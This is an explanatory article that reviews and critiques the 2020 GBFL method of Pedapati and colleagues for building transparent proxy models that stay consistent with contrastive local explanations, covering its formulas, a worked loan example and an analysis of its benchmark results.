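# Building a transparent global model from local contrastive explanations: the 2020 method of Pedapati, Balakrishnan, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar

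## Local explanations, global stand-ins and why they can disagree

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. Developers usually build one by fitting a model to past examples, and many of the accurate ones are black boxes. Anyone with access can see what a black box predicts for a given input, but no one can follow how it computes the prediction. Neural networks are the standard example. A transparent model, such as a decision tree with four or five yes/no questions, is simple enough for a person to trace each decision.

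A local explanation of a black box accounts for one prediction, such as why an applicant was rejected, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. One common way to get a global explanation is to train a transparent model, called a proxy model, to imitate the black box, and then read the proxy. The proxy's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same prediction as the black box.

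In this arrangement, the proxy need not agree with the local explanations. In *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (NeurIPS 2020), Pedapati and three colleagues at IBM Research asked whether a single transparent model could be both accurate and consistent with a local method's explanations of the black box. Their method, Global Boolean Feature Learning (GBFL), turns local explanations into yes/no rules and trains a small transparent model on those rules. Their experiments cover tabular data, where each input is a row of named features such as age, debt and salary.

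### A proxy that contradicts an explanation

The method's local explanations are contrastive, meaning that they compare an input with altered versions of itself. Pedapati and colleagues give the example of a 27-year-old loan applicant who owes 30,000 and earns 50,000, and whom a black-box model rejects. If the debt falls to 20,000 and nothing else changes, the model still rejects the applicant. This new profile is a pertinent positive (PP), a pared-down version of the input that the model still puts in the same class. If the salary rises to 70,000 instead, the model approves the applicant. That profile is a pertinent negative (PN), a version of the input with a few features changed so that the model puts it in another class. With everything else fixed, the rejection therefore depended on the salary but not on the last 10,000 of debt.

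In an invented example, a bank uses a complex black box that in effect approves applicants who earn at least 60,000 and rejects the rest. The bank has records of 1,000 past applicants. Of the 700 who rent their homes, 690 earn less than 60,000, and of the 300 who own their homes, 290 earn at least that much. Someone trains a proxy on the black box's predictions and gets a one-question tree that approves owners and rejects renters. It agrees with the black box on 980 of the 1,000 records, a fidelity of 98%.

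Suppose the applicant who earns 50,000 is a renter. The black box rejects her at that salary but would approve her at 70,000, so the bank can truthfully tell her that a higher salary would have changed the outcome. The proxy rejects her at both salaries because she rents, so an auditor who reads it would conclude that salary plays no part. Her PN falls among renters who earn 60,000 or more, and they make up only 10 of the 1,000 records, so errors there have little effect on the proxy's 98% fidelity. Because a PN is a constructed input, it can easily fall where real records are scarce and a fidelity score barely tests the proxy. Pedapati and colleagues therefore count a proxy as consistent on an input only if it also respects that input's PP and PN.

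Pedapati and colleagues care about this mainly because of finance and healthcare, where they want both local and global explanations to be faithful to the deployed model. Financial auditors need to trace decisions, and a proxy used in place of the real model during an audit needs, in their view, stronger guarantees that it replicates the model's behaviour. Different people also receive different explanations. A credit-approval tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an IBM software toolkit, distinguishes between the data scientist who evaluates a model before deployment, the loan officer who makes the final decision and the customer who wants reasons for the result. The data scientist needs a global explanation and the customer a local one. If the two conflict, the bank has given incompatible descriptions of the same model.

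### Pertinent positives and negatives, exactly

The formal definitions need some notation. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ its class, and $C(x,y)$ the black box's confidence, a probability, that $x$ belongs to $y$. Feature $j$ has a lower bound $L_j$, an upper bound $U_j$ and a base value $b_j$, which is the least informative value the feature can take. Users can choose base values from knowledge of the domain or fall back on a default such as the median. The PP is then

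$$
p(x)=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\max\Big\{\max_{\tilde y\neq y}C(\delta,\tilde y)-C(\delta,y),\;-\kappa\Big\}
$$

subject to $L_j\le\delta_j\le U_j$ and $\|\delta-b\|_0\le k$, with $\delta_j\le x_j$ where $x_j\ge b_j$ and $\delta_j\ge x_j$ where $x_j\le b_j$.

Here $\delta$ is a candidate PP. The inner difference is the confidence in the strongest rival class minus the confidence in $y$, so a negative number means that the candidate stays in class $y$. The constant $\kappa$ sets the lead beyond which more confidence in $y$ no longer lowers the score. With $\kappa=0.2$, a candidate at 70% for rejection and 30% for approval has a difference of −0.4, but the outer maximum raises its score to −0.2, the same as for a candidate at 60% and 40%. The expression $\|\delta-b\|_0$ counts the features on which the candidate differs from the base values, and $k$ caps that count. With 20 features and $k=3$,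 at least 17 features of the PP keep their base values.

The last pair of constraints allows features to move from $x$ towards the base values. As printed, the constraints block movement on one side only. One of the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020) pointed out that a candidate could overshoot the base value and end up farther from it than $x$ was. The constraints are clearly meant to ensure that a PP deviates less from the base values than the input does.

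For the PN, $\delta$ stands for the change to the input instead of the new point:

$$
n(x)=\arg\min_{x+\delta}\;\max\Big\{C(x+\delta,y)-\max_{\tilde y\neq y}C(x+\delta,\tilde y),\;-\kappa\Big\}
$$

subject to the same bounds and $\|\delta\|_0\le k$, with $\delta_j\ge0$ where $x_j\ge b_j$ and $\delta_j\le0$ where $x_j\le b_j$. The confidence terms have traded places, so the search now looks for a point where some other class wins by at least $\kappa$. The cap $k$ applies to the number of features that differ from $x$, and every change must lead away from the base value.

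These direction constraints are more restrictive than the loan example suggests. The applicant's two altered profiles qualify only if the base value is 20,000 or less for debt and 50,000 or less for salary. If an applicant's salary is below the base value, the second equation allows the search to lower it but never to raise it, so the method cannot give the explanation "you needed to earn more". With the median as the base value, this affects about half of all applicants, the lower-paid half, whom a lender is more likely to turn down for low pay. A user can avoid the problem by setting the base salary to zero, but has to know to do so.

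### Where the explanations come from

The terms "pertinent positive" (PP) and "pertinent negative" (PN) come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but if there is no sputum and there are no chills, the doctor diagnoses flu. The symptoms the patient has are PPs, and the missing symptoms that point to flu are PNs. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied both ideas to neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing*. Their software finds PPs only by deleting parts of the input and PNs only by adding to it. For an image of a handwritten 3, the PP is a set of pixels sufficient to keep the classification, and the PN is a short horizontal stroke at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5.

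This works well for white digits on a black background, where a pixel value of zero means that nothing is there. It often makes no sense for a table, where an age of zero, for example, does not mean that the age is missing. The 2018 method also requires full access to the network because it follows the network's gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes). Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019), and GBFL uses their version to produce its PPs and PNs.

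The 2019 software needs only the black box's class probabilities. It estimates gradients by changing the input slightly in random directions and measuring how the probabilities change. In the experiments, it used 50 random directions at each of 100 steps, or roughly 5,000 calls to the model per search. Base values default to the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones. Since categories have no natural order, the software places them on a scale from 0 to 1 by rarity. If value A occurs 11 times, B 6 times and C once, they are placed at 0, 0.5 and 1. Moving away from the base value then means moving towards rarer categories.

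The software does not enforce the cap $k$ either. In place of a hard limit it adds an elastic-net penalty to the quantity it minimises, which for a PN is

$$
\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2 .
$$

The first term, the sum of the absolute changes, tends to push small changes to exactly zero, and the second, the sum of the squared changes, discourages large ones. For a PP, the same penalty applies to the distance from the base values. The search therefore determines how many features are involved, and raising $\beta$ tends to reduce that number but doesn't fix it in advance. This matters for GBFL because the length of its rules depends on how many features the explanations involve. The direction rule is also looser. A PN's features must lie at least as far from the base values as before, but they can be on either side, so a below-median salary can move above the median.

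On five datasets, with decision trees and random forests (large collections of trees that vote) as the black boxes, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that every PP kept the predicted class and every PN changed it. This mainly confirms that the software works, because the search looks for points with exactly this property. They also compared their method with LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model near the input. The PNs they built from LIME's output changed the class only 9% to 49% of the time, but LIME was not designed to produce PNs.

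In the same paper, the authors also explained a decision tree and compared each explanation with the path that the input took through the tree. For more than 80% of inputs in two of the datasets, the important PP features matched questions near the top of the path and the PN features matched questions near the bottom. They take this to mean that many inputs in a class share the same PP, which makes PPs somewhat global, while PNs depend heavily on the particular input. If explanations do repeat in this way, collecting them could reveal something about the whole model.

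PNs are also closely related to counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have produced a different outcome, and a large literature already covers how to find one. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, define the search for a PN as finding the smallest change $\delta$ such that the classifier gives $x+\delta$ another class. If $x+\delta$ is written as $x'$, this is the same problem as finding a counterfactual, because Artelt and Hammer leave out the direction constraint. With the constraint, PNs are a subset of counterfactuals. For example, if cutting the applicant's debt to 5,000 would have won approval, that change is a counterfactual, but the equation for $n(x)$ excludes it whenever the base value of debt is below 30,000.

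Artelt and Hammer also point out that a PP can be uninformative. If the black box puts the all-base-values input in the same class as $x$, the sparsest PP is that input, with every feature switched off, and the applicant learns nothing from it. They suggest giving only the PN in that case or forcing some features to keep their original values. Since the base-value input has to belong to some class, the problem can affect the PPs of every input in that class.

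### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a black box is usually not worth doing for decisions such as bail, parole or medical treatment, and that developers should build an interpretable model from the start. A proxy cannot match the black box everywhere, since a perfect match would make the black box redundant. If a proxy agrees with the black box 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which ones.

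Her second complaint is that a proxy can match the predictions while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a proxy could use race even if COMPAS doesn't depend on it beyond those correlations. In the invented bank example above, home ownership plays the role of race.

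Local consistency partly answers this second complaint. The home-ownership proxy passes a fidelity test but fails when checked on the renter's PN. But local consistency still compares only predictions, on an input and two altered copies of it. This makes a mismatch of features easier to detect, but agreement does not establish that the proxy and the black box compute the same thing. Pedapati and colleagues warn that their models remain proxies and may not fully replicate the black box's reasoning. Some of the same researchers had reported a year earlier that experts in finance, healthcare and other industries were moving away from proxy methods such as LIME because these did not meet their regulatory standards.

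The main disagreement is about accuracy. Rudin holds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, a learned list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates. Rudin also reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though this is based on experience in several fields rather than a systematic survey. Pedapati and colleagues accept that interpretable methods for tabular data can compete, but say that black boxes have shown higher accuracy and that many users still prefer them. If Rudin is right about a given problem, a bank can deploy a transparent model and does not need a proxy, but an auditor who has to examine a black box already in use does not have that choice.

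## How explanations become rules, and what the rules look like

Pedapati and colleagues get from local explanations to a transparent model in five steps:

1. Find a PP and a PN for every training example, using the 2019 software.
2. Place a grid of thresholds along each feature.
3. Write one clause per training example from its PP and PN, rounding every threshold to the grid. A clause is a list of conditions joined by AND.
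4. Score every training example on every clause, 1 if the clause is true of it and 0 if not.
5. Fit a small decision tree or a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the scores, converted into a probability) to the table of scores.

The final model's inputs are these zeros and ones, not debts or salaries. Each split in a tree therefore checks whether a particular clause, such as clause 412, is true of the applicant.

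### The grid

Rounding the numbers in the explanations to shared thresholds reduces the number of distinct clauses. With the raw numbers, almost every clause would be unique. For example, one applicant's PP might have a debt of 19,800 and another's a debt of 20,300, and rounding both to the same threshold gives the same condition.

To place the thresholds, Pedapati and colleagues first estimate how common each value of a feature is. For feature $j$, with observed values $P_j$, the kernel density estimate is

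$$
f_j(x)=\frac{1}{B\,|P_j|}\sum_{p\in P_j}K\!\left(\frac{x-p}{B}\right).
$$

$K$ is a bump-shaped function and $B$ sets its width, so the formula puts a small bump on each observed value and adds the bumps up. Let $F_j(x)$ be the area under this curve to the left of $x$. The grid starts at the feature's lower bound $L_j$ and ends at its upper bound $U_j$, and the points in between satisfy

$$
F_j(g_n)=\frac{n}{N},\qquad n=1,\dots,N-1.
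$$

Each of the $N$ intervals then holds about the same share of the data, and the thresholds are closest together where values are most common. The paper's *Supplement* (2020) lists 10 grid points per feature for the two healthcare datasets, 20 for Waveform and 30 for the other three.

### One clause, worked through

The rejected loan applicant from the previous section is 27, owes 30,000 and earns 50,000. The base values and grids in this example are invented. The base values are a debt of 0, an age of 35 and a salary of 40,000. Under the formal definition, her PP has a debt of 20,000 and base values for everything else. Her PN has a salary of 70,000 and otherwise matches her. The debt grid has points at 0, 15,000, 25,000, 35,000, 45,000 and 60,000, and the salary grid has points at 20,000, 30,000, 45,000, 60,000 and 75,000. The skip parameter Δ is 1.

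The condition on debt comes from the PP. The PP's debt value of 20,000 is above the base value, so the lower bound is the nearest grid point below 20,000, which is 15,000. For the upper bound, the algorithm takes the first grid point above the applicant's own debt, 35,000, and moves Δ steps further, to 45,000.

The PN supplies the condition on salary in the same way. The upper bound is the nearest grid point below the PN's 70,000, which is 60,000. The first grid point below the applicant's own salary is 45,000, and one more step gives a lower bound of 30,000. Age gets no condition, because the PP leaves it at its base value and the PN leaves it unchanged. The clause is

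$$
15{,}000\le\text{debt}<45{,}000\quad\text{AND}\quad 30{,}000\le\text{salary}<60{,}000 .
$$

| Profile | Debt | Age | Salary | Black box | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30,000 | 27 | 50,000 | reject | true |
| PP | 20,000 | 35 | 40,000 | reject | true |
| PN | 30,000 | 27 | 70,000 | approve | false |

Rounding the PP's debt down keeps the PP inside the clause, and rounding the PN's salary down keeps the PN outside it. Rounding the salary works only if a grid point lies between the applicant's salary and the PN's. If a salary of 58,000 had been enough for approval, the grid would have had no point between 50,000 and 58,000, and the published pseudocode doesn't cover that case.

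The explanations justify only two of the four bounds, a debt of at least 15,000 and a salary under 60,000. With those alone, the clause would also be true of a retired 70-year-old with no salary and a large mortgage, whom the black box might well approve. The search for PPs and PNs stays close to the original input, so it gives no information about someone so different. The two outer bounds keep the clause near the applicant, and Δ sets how near. The debt range would end at 35,000 with Δ = 0 and at 60,000 with Δ = 2. A small Δ gives clauses that cover few other people, while a large one extends them into regions that the search did not cover. Pedapati and colleagues choose Δ by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the training data, and the *Supplement* lists values from 2 to 4.

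Short explanations should also produce short clauses. The cap $k$ applies to the PP and the PN separately, so a clause built from both involves at most $2k$ features. In the loan example, $k$ is 1 and the clause has two features. With $k=3$, a clause could have six features and, with two bounds on each, twelve inequalities. The 2019 software does not fix $k$, but according to the *Supplement*, $k$ is typically the same for many training examples.

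### Two gaps in the description

Before any rounding, the final version of the paper defines the clause for an input $x$ as a product of conditions on a new input $z$:

$$
\prod_{j:\,p_j>b_j}\!\mathbf 1(z_j>p_j)\prod_{j:\,p_j<b_j}\!\mathbf 1(z_j<p_j)\prod_{j:\,n_j>b_j}\!\mathbf 1(z_j<n_j)\prod_{j:\,n_j<b_j}\!\mathbf 1(z_j>n_j)
$$

Here $p$ is the PP, $n$ the PN and $b$ the base values, and each $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The third product covers every feature on which the PN lies above the base value, whether or not the PN changed that feature. In the loan example, the PN keeps the applicant's debt of 30,000, which is above the base value of 0, so the clause would require a debt below 30,000. The fourth product would also require an age above 27. The applicant fails both conditions, so the clause would be false for the person it is supposed to describe.

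Pedapati and colleagues probably meant the formula to cover only the features that the PN changes, which would remove both conditions. The $2k$ limit depends on that restriction, because without it almost any feature that differs from its base value gets a condition.

The other gap is in the last step. Pedapati and colleagues do not say whether GBFL's tree learns to predict each training example's true label or the black box's prediction. They do specify the target for two of the methods they compare against, where one tree learns from the original data and another from the black box's predictions. If GBFL's tree learns from true labels, the black box influences it only through the clauses, and the tree is trained to disagree with the black box wherever the black box is wrong. That tree would be a less natural proxy than one trained on the predictions.

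### Why the finished tree can still contradict an explanation

Each clause fits the explanation it came from, but the tree may not fit every explanation. A tree of height five can hold at most 31 clauses, and the training set may produce thousands, so most explanations have no clause of their own in the tree. Suppose the chosen clauses have conditions only on debt and age. The loan applicant and her PN differ only in salary, so they follow the same path and get the same prediction, which contradicts the explanation.

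A tree can also classify an input differently from its PP. Another applicant might have produced the clause "debt from 25,000 to under 60,000 AND salary from 30,000 to under 60,000". This clause is true of the first applicant, who owes 30,000, and false of her PP, which has a debt of 20,000. If the tree splits on it first, the two go down different branches and may end up in different classes. In a logistic regression, other clauses can outweigh the one that separates an input from its PN.

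The last step doesn't correct for this, because the table of scores has rows only for the training examples. The PPs and PNs are used to build the columns, but the tree gets no penalty for misclassifying them. Only testing can show how often the trees agree with the explanations.

### The published rules

Pedapati and colleagues list the four most important clauses for Sky Survey, a dataset of Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) records used to classify objects as stars, galaxies or quasars. Each clause has conditions on the same nine features. The most important clause is:

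| Feature | Range | What the feature records |
|---|---|---|
| dirf1 | 0 to 1.51 | no definition given |
| dirf2 | 0 to 0.66 | no definition given |
| dirf3 | 0 to 0.26 | no definition given |
| redshift | 0 to 0.80 | how far the object's light has stretched |
| ra | 137.26 to 233.35 | position in the sky |
| dec | 0 to 14.42 | position in the sky |
| plate | 0 to 1,770.52 | metal plate used at the telescope |
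| mjd | 42,354.42 to 57,481 | date of observation |
| fiberid | 419.36 to 629.05 | optical fibre that carried the light |

Pedapati and colleagues do not define the three dirf features, so a reader who learns that dirf1 is below 1.51 would still have to find out what it measures. The features may be derived from other columns, since OpenML, an online dataset repository, lists no columns with such names in a Sloan table of this kind.

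Three other features, the plate number, date and fibre number, describe the observation rather than the object, and together they identify a spectrum. According to SDSS's *Getting Started with Optical Data*, each plate is an aluminium disc with a hole for every object in one patch of sky, and staff plug an optical fibre into each hole by hand. If they use a plate again on another night, the same fibre number can belong to a different object, so a fibre number between 419 and 629 has no astronomical meaning.

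Plate numbers could still help a classifier, because different Sloan programmes used different ranges of plates and selected their targets differently. A limit of 1,770 restricts the clause to the earlier programmes. If the network learned to use plate numbers as a shortcut, the clause would help its developers notice, as a global explanation should. Pedapati and colleagues do not comment on the clause.

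They note that mjd, redshift and dec each have the same range in all four clauses, and take this as a sign that these three features and their ranges are probably the most important. For mjd, this is a mistake. The unit is days, and the lower bound of 42,354 falls in November 1974, but the survey has been working only since 1998, according to SDSS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The upper bound, in 2016, appears to be the end of the grid. The condition therefore recurs because it is true of essentially every object in the data.

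The same bound shows that the printed clauses do not come from the grid that the paper describes, because a threshold that divides the data into equal shares cannot lie more than twenty years before the first observation. The number 42,354.42 is 14/19 of 57,481, which fits a grid of 20 evenly spaced points starting at zero, and the fiberid bounds are all multiples of about 52.42. The *Supplement*, however, lists 30 points for this dataset. Following the published description would therefore produce different clauses.

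WDBC, a dataset of 569 breast masses, has the longest clauses. Its 30 features are measurements of cell nuclei in a microscope image, and the top clause has conditions on all 30. Either the PP and PN that produced this clause involved all 30 features between them, so at least one of them involved 15 or more, or the code added conditions for features in neither.

Many of these conditions are redundant. *Toy datasets*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, lists the smallest and largest value of each feature. For 11 of the 30 features, the clause's only bound lies at or beyond the edge of the data. For instance, it requires a mean perimeter of at most 188.5, which is the largest in the dataset. Some of the other 19 features nearly repeat each other. The clause requires a "worst" radius (the mean of the three largest) of at least 17.29 and a worst area of at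 least 863.33, but a circle of radius 17.29 already has an area of about 939.

The top clause for Magic, another astronomy dataset, is much easier to read. Three of its seven conditions are always true, because they only require a length, a width and an angle to be at least zero. The other four require one feature to be between 2.94 and 3.63, the angle to be at most 6.21 and another feature to be at least zero. The software found no PNs for Magic, so each clause comes from a PP alone and can use at most $k$ features instead of $2k$.

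It is also unclear which model used the Sky Survey clauses. The final paper attributes them to the decision tree, but the *Supplement* attributes the same clauses, with the same bounds, to logistic regression. A June 2020 preprint by Pedapati and colleagues contains both attributions. The clauses show what GBFL can produce, but they are weak evidence about what the tree in the benchmarks relied on.

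### Are the rules readable?

Pedapati and colleagues describe the resulting model as "reasonably easy to parse", and definitely easier than the black box. The second claim is hard to dispute, since a person can work out the tree's prediction by hand, checking each bound in turn.

In the NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Pedapati and colleagues, the first reviewer rejected the phrase, arguing that long clauses with many repeated conditions make the tree hard to read. The second reviewer asked how much more complicated GBFL's tree is than an ordinary tree of the same height, which also approximates the black box. The published clauses allow a rough answer. An ordinary tree of height five compares one feature with one threshold at each question, so a decision takes at most five comparisons. A Sky Survey clause can set two bounds on each of nine features, so it takes up to 18 comparisons, and a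 path through five clauses takes up to 90.

A negative answer is also harder to interpret. If an ordinary tree tests whether a salary is below 60,000, a negative answer means the salary is 60,000 or more, but if a clause with 18 bounds is false, the reader knows only that at least one bound fails. Someone whose path consists mostly of negative answers therefore learns mainly which combinations of bounds they don't meet.

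After reading the authors' reply, the first reviewer accepted that the length of a clause follows from the sparsity of the PPs and PNs, but asked whether some conditions could be dropped without much loss of accuracy or consistency. The edge-of-data conditions in the WDBC and Magic clauses would be obvious candidates, since deleting them changes no score on the existing data. The second reviewer wrote that the reply did not address the comparison with ordinary trees. The meta-reviewer was positive about the idea and the evaluation, but asked the authors to make clear that the method suits only tabular data and models without long conjunctions.

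In the final version, Pedapati and colleagues kept their phrase and added that the clauses are likely to be much more concise than the full set of features. The Sky Survey clauses, which use nine of the dataset's 17 features, somewhat support this, but the top WDBC clause contradicts it.

Some reviewers also doubted that the method scales. GBFL generates one clause per training example, and the second reviewer asked how large the set of clauses gets. The final paper does not report this. Credit Card has 30,000 records, and the experiments use 75% of each dataset for training, so there could be up to 22,500 clauses and a table of about 506 million scores. Rounding to the grid reduces these numbers by merging an unreported number of clauses. The searches may take more computation than the table. At the 2019 paper's settings of roughly 5,000 calls to the black box per search, finding a PP and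 a PN for each training example would take about 225 million calls. A user could reduce both the calls and the table size by generating clauses for only a sample of the examples, but might miss explanations that apply to few people.

The dispute over readability rests on the opinions of a few researchers, because Pedapati and colleagues ran no user study. They could have given loan officers either a GBFL tree or an ordinary one, asked them to predict what the black box would do with new applicants, and compared the two groups' speed and errors.

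## How consistent and how accurate the models were

To test how often the finished trees agree with the explanations, Pedapati and colleagues defined a score called local consistency. Let $B(x)$ be the black box's prediction for an input $x$ and $T(x)$ the proxy's, and let $p(x)$ and $n(x)$ be the input's PP and PN. The input passes only if all three of these conditions hold:

$$
T(x)=B(x),\qquad T(p(x))=B(x),\qquad T(n(x))\neq B(x).
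$$

The proxy must match the black box on the input, give the PP that same class, and give the PN a different one. The loss $\lambda(x)$ is 0 if the input passes and 1 if any condition fails, and the local consistency over a dataset $D$ is

$$
C=1-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lambda(x),
$$

which is the share of inputs that pass. True labels don't enter into it, so a proxy loses nothing by copying the black box's mistakes.

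The invented bank from the first section illustrates the scoring. Its black box approves anyone who earns at least 60,000. Suppose a proxy approves all homeowners, plus renters who earn at least 65,000. The base values are a salary of 40,000 and a rented home, and every applicant's PP has exactly these values. The black box rejects the three applicants below and their PPs but approves their PNs.

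| Applicant | Salary in the PN | Proxy on input | Proxy on PP | Proxy on PN | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter earning 50,000 | 70,000 | reject | reject | approve | yes |
| Renter earning 58,000 | 62,000 | reject | reject | reject | no |
| Owner earning 50,000 | 70,000 | approve | reject | approve | no |

One of the three applicants passes, so local consistency is 33%. Considered separately, the PP condition holds for all three applicants and the PN condition holds for two.

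The owner's case shows a weakness in the PN condition when it is used alone. The proxy approves her at either salary, so its decision doesn't depend on salary. She still meets the PN condition, because the proxy's prediction for her PN differs from the black box's prediction for her. Pedapati and colleagues report separate PP and PN scores alongside the full score, and these appear to leave out the condition on the input. A high PN score can therefore come partly from the proxy's errors on the inputs.

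A proxy that gives every input the same class has a full score of zero, because whenever it is right about the input, it is wrong about the PN. A proxy that picks a class at random for each of the three points would score 12.5% on average with two classes and 7.4% with three.

The paper's third NeurIPS reviewer asked why the PN only has to change class, when a consistent proxy should give it the same class as the black box does. The two rules differ only when there are more than two classes. For example, if the black box classifies an object as a galaxy and its PN as a quasar, a proxy that classifies the PN as a star still passes under the looser rule. That rule fits the definition of a PN, which requires only some other class, but an astronomer told "this change would make it a quasar" would find that the proxy contradicts that explanation. The stricter rule could not raise any scores, and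 could lower them only on Sky Survey and Waveform, the two datasets with three classes.

### The benchmark

The experiments used six public datasets: Sky Survey, Magic, WDBC, Diabetes (healthcare), Credit Card (finance) and Waveform (signal processing). For each dataset, Pedapati and colleagues tried different neural network designs and used the best as the black box. They randomly split the data into 75% for training and 25% for testing, and repeated this five times. They compared methods with paired t-tests, which check whether the average difference between two methods is large relative to its variation across splits.

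Every proxy in the benchmark is a decision tree of height five or less. GBFL's tree uses the clauses as its inputs, and its three rivals use the original features:

- The ordinary tree learns from the original data and never sees the black box.
- The distilled tree learns from the black box's predictions on the same data. Distillation is the standard way to train a proxy.
- The augmented tree learns from the original data plus the PP and PN of each example. The idea follows earlier work in which people supplied the altered examples.

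The software found no PNs for Magic or Diabetes, so the scores for those two datasets drop the PN condition. Dhurandhar and colleagues had noted earlier that PNs are harder to find than PPs. When an input lies well inside its class, most early steps of the search leave the class unchanged, so the search has few candidates to choose from. Dropping the condition makes the test much easier, because a proxy that always gives the same answer now passes whenever the black box gives that answer. With two classes, the better constant answer therefore scores at least 50%.

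### The scores

Local consistency, in per cent:

| Proxy | Sky Survey | Credit Card | Magic | Diabetes | Waveform | WDBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBFL | 48.84 | 7.03 | 56.76 | 68.75 | 19.55 | 50.12 |
| Ordinary tree | 31.08 | 3.51 | 54.04 | 61.97 | 12.52 | 18.79 |
| Distilled tree | 33.59 | 4.52 | 56.04 | 64.58 | 5.48 | 22.47 |
| Augmented tree | 3.86 | 2.01 | 57.24 | 58.85 | 7.03 | 5.92 |

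Accuracy on the test data, in per cent:

| Model | Sky Survey | Credit Card | Magic | Diabetes | Waveform | WDBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 99.68 | 69.4 | 88.98 | 83 | 85.8 | 96.1 |
| GBFL | 97.68 | 59.9 | 77.30 | 75 | 75.48 | 93 |
| Ordinary tree | 99.2 | 60.7 | 79.24 | 75.10 | 75.92 | 93 |
| Distilled tree | 92.88 | 48.6 | 79.96 | 77.08 | 61.2 | 92.01 |
| Augmented tree | 96.21 | 58.4 | 77.8 | 71.87 | 74.72 | 95.07 |

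GBFL has the highest consistency on every dataset except Magic, where the augmented tree is half a point ahead. Its lead is largest on WDBC, at 50.12% against 22.47% for the next-best method, and on Sky Survey, at 48.84% against 33.59%.

GBFL's advantage comes mostly from PNs. It has the best PN score on all four datasets that have PNs, such as WDBC, where it scores 61.01% against 33.03% for the distilled tree. On PPs it leads on only three of six datasets, by narrow margins, and its 56.23% on Credit Card is the lowest of the four models. This pattern is consistent with how GBFL builds its clauses, each of which has a boundary between an input and its PN. As Pedapati and colleagues point out, it is also consistent with the small or absent gains on Magic and Diabetes.

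The GBFL tree is more consistent than the ordinary tree and only slightly less accurate, by at most 1.94 points. It is between 2 and 11.7 points less accurate than the black-box network, so replacing the network with it would usually lead to noticeably more errors.

Pedapati and colleagues find the accuracy especially promising because the features are built "without access to the original data". This overstates the disadvantage, because the clauses, the grid and the tree's table of scores all come from the training data, and a large set of clauses can preserve a lot of detail.

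GBFL's absolute scores are much less impressive than its ranking. Even on its best datasets with PNs, it fails on about half of the inputs. On Credit Card it scores 7.03%, below the 12.5% that random guessing would achieve, and the other three trees score even lower. On Magic it scores 56.76%, but a constant answer would get at least 50%.

### How closely the trees match the networks

An input can fail because the proxy contradicts the explanation or disagrees with the black box about the input itself. The second reviewer asked for fidelity, which would help separate the two causes, but the final paper doesn't report it.

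The published scores do put limits on it. On Credit Card, 56.23% of inputs meet the PP condition and 74.87% meet the PN condition. These add up to 131.10%, so at least 31.10% of inputs must meet both. Only 7.03% meet all three conditions. The proxy must therefore disagree with the network on at least the remaining 24.07%. If $F$ is the fidelity and $C^{PP}$ and $C^{PN}$ are the separate scores, then

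$$
1-F\;\ge\;C^{PP}+C^{PN}-1-C .
$$

For Waveform, the same calculation gives 84.66 + 65.18 − 100 − 19.55, or 30.29%. In the bank example, it gives one applicant in three, the home owner.

This assumes that the separate scores leave out the condition on the input, and that all the scores come from the same inputs. The Magic results support the first assumption. Magic has no PNs, so its full score covers only the input and the PP together. GBFL's full score is 56.76%, while its score on PPs alone is 61.68%. The two would be equal if the PP score included the input.

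Accuracy gives further limits. Whenever the proxy and the network are both right, they agree, so fidelity is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 100%. Whenever only one of them is right, they disagree, so fidelity is at most 100% minus the gap between their accuracies. Taking the tighter limit in each case gives these ranges for GBFL:

| Dataset | Lowest possible fidelity (%) | Highest possible fidelity (%) |
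|---|---|---|
| Sky Survey | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| WDBC | 89.1 | 96.9 |
| Magic | 66.3 | 88.3 |
| Waveform | 61.3 | 69.7 |
| Diabetes | 58.0 | 92.0 |
| Credit Card | 29.3 | 75.9 |

On Waveform, the GBFL tree contradicts the network's predictions for at least three inputs in ten. Rudin argued against proxies with an example that was wrong 10% of the time. The ordinary tree has a similar minimum disagreement on Waveform, 29.5%, so five levels may be too few to imitate that network. On Credit Card, the ordinary tree's minimum is only 8.7%, so GBFL could match the network less often there than a tree trained without it.

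The Sky Survey results are the best evidence for the paper's premise that a model with high fidelity can still contradict the explanations of the model it imitates. The ordinary tree is right on 99.2% of objects and the network on 99.68%, so they agree on at least 98.9%. Yet the ordinary tree passes the consistency test on only 31.08%. For about two thirds of the objects, it gives the network's answer but conflicts with the network's explanation, much as the home-ownership proxy does. GBFL reduces that share to about half.

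### Weak rivals and small samples

The distilled tree is the most important comparison, and its results look wrong. On Sky Survey, the network's predictions are almost identical to the true labels, so a tree trained on either should perform about the same. But the ordinary tree reaches 99.2% accuracy and the distilled tree only 92.88%. The distilled tree is 6.8 points less accurate than the network, so it must disagree with the network on at least 6.8% of objects. The ordinary tree disagrees on at most 1.1%, even though only the distilled tree was trained to imitate the network. On Waveform, the distilled tree is nearly 15 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Pedapati and colleagues do not comment on either result. One possible explanation is a fault in how they trained the distilled tree.

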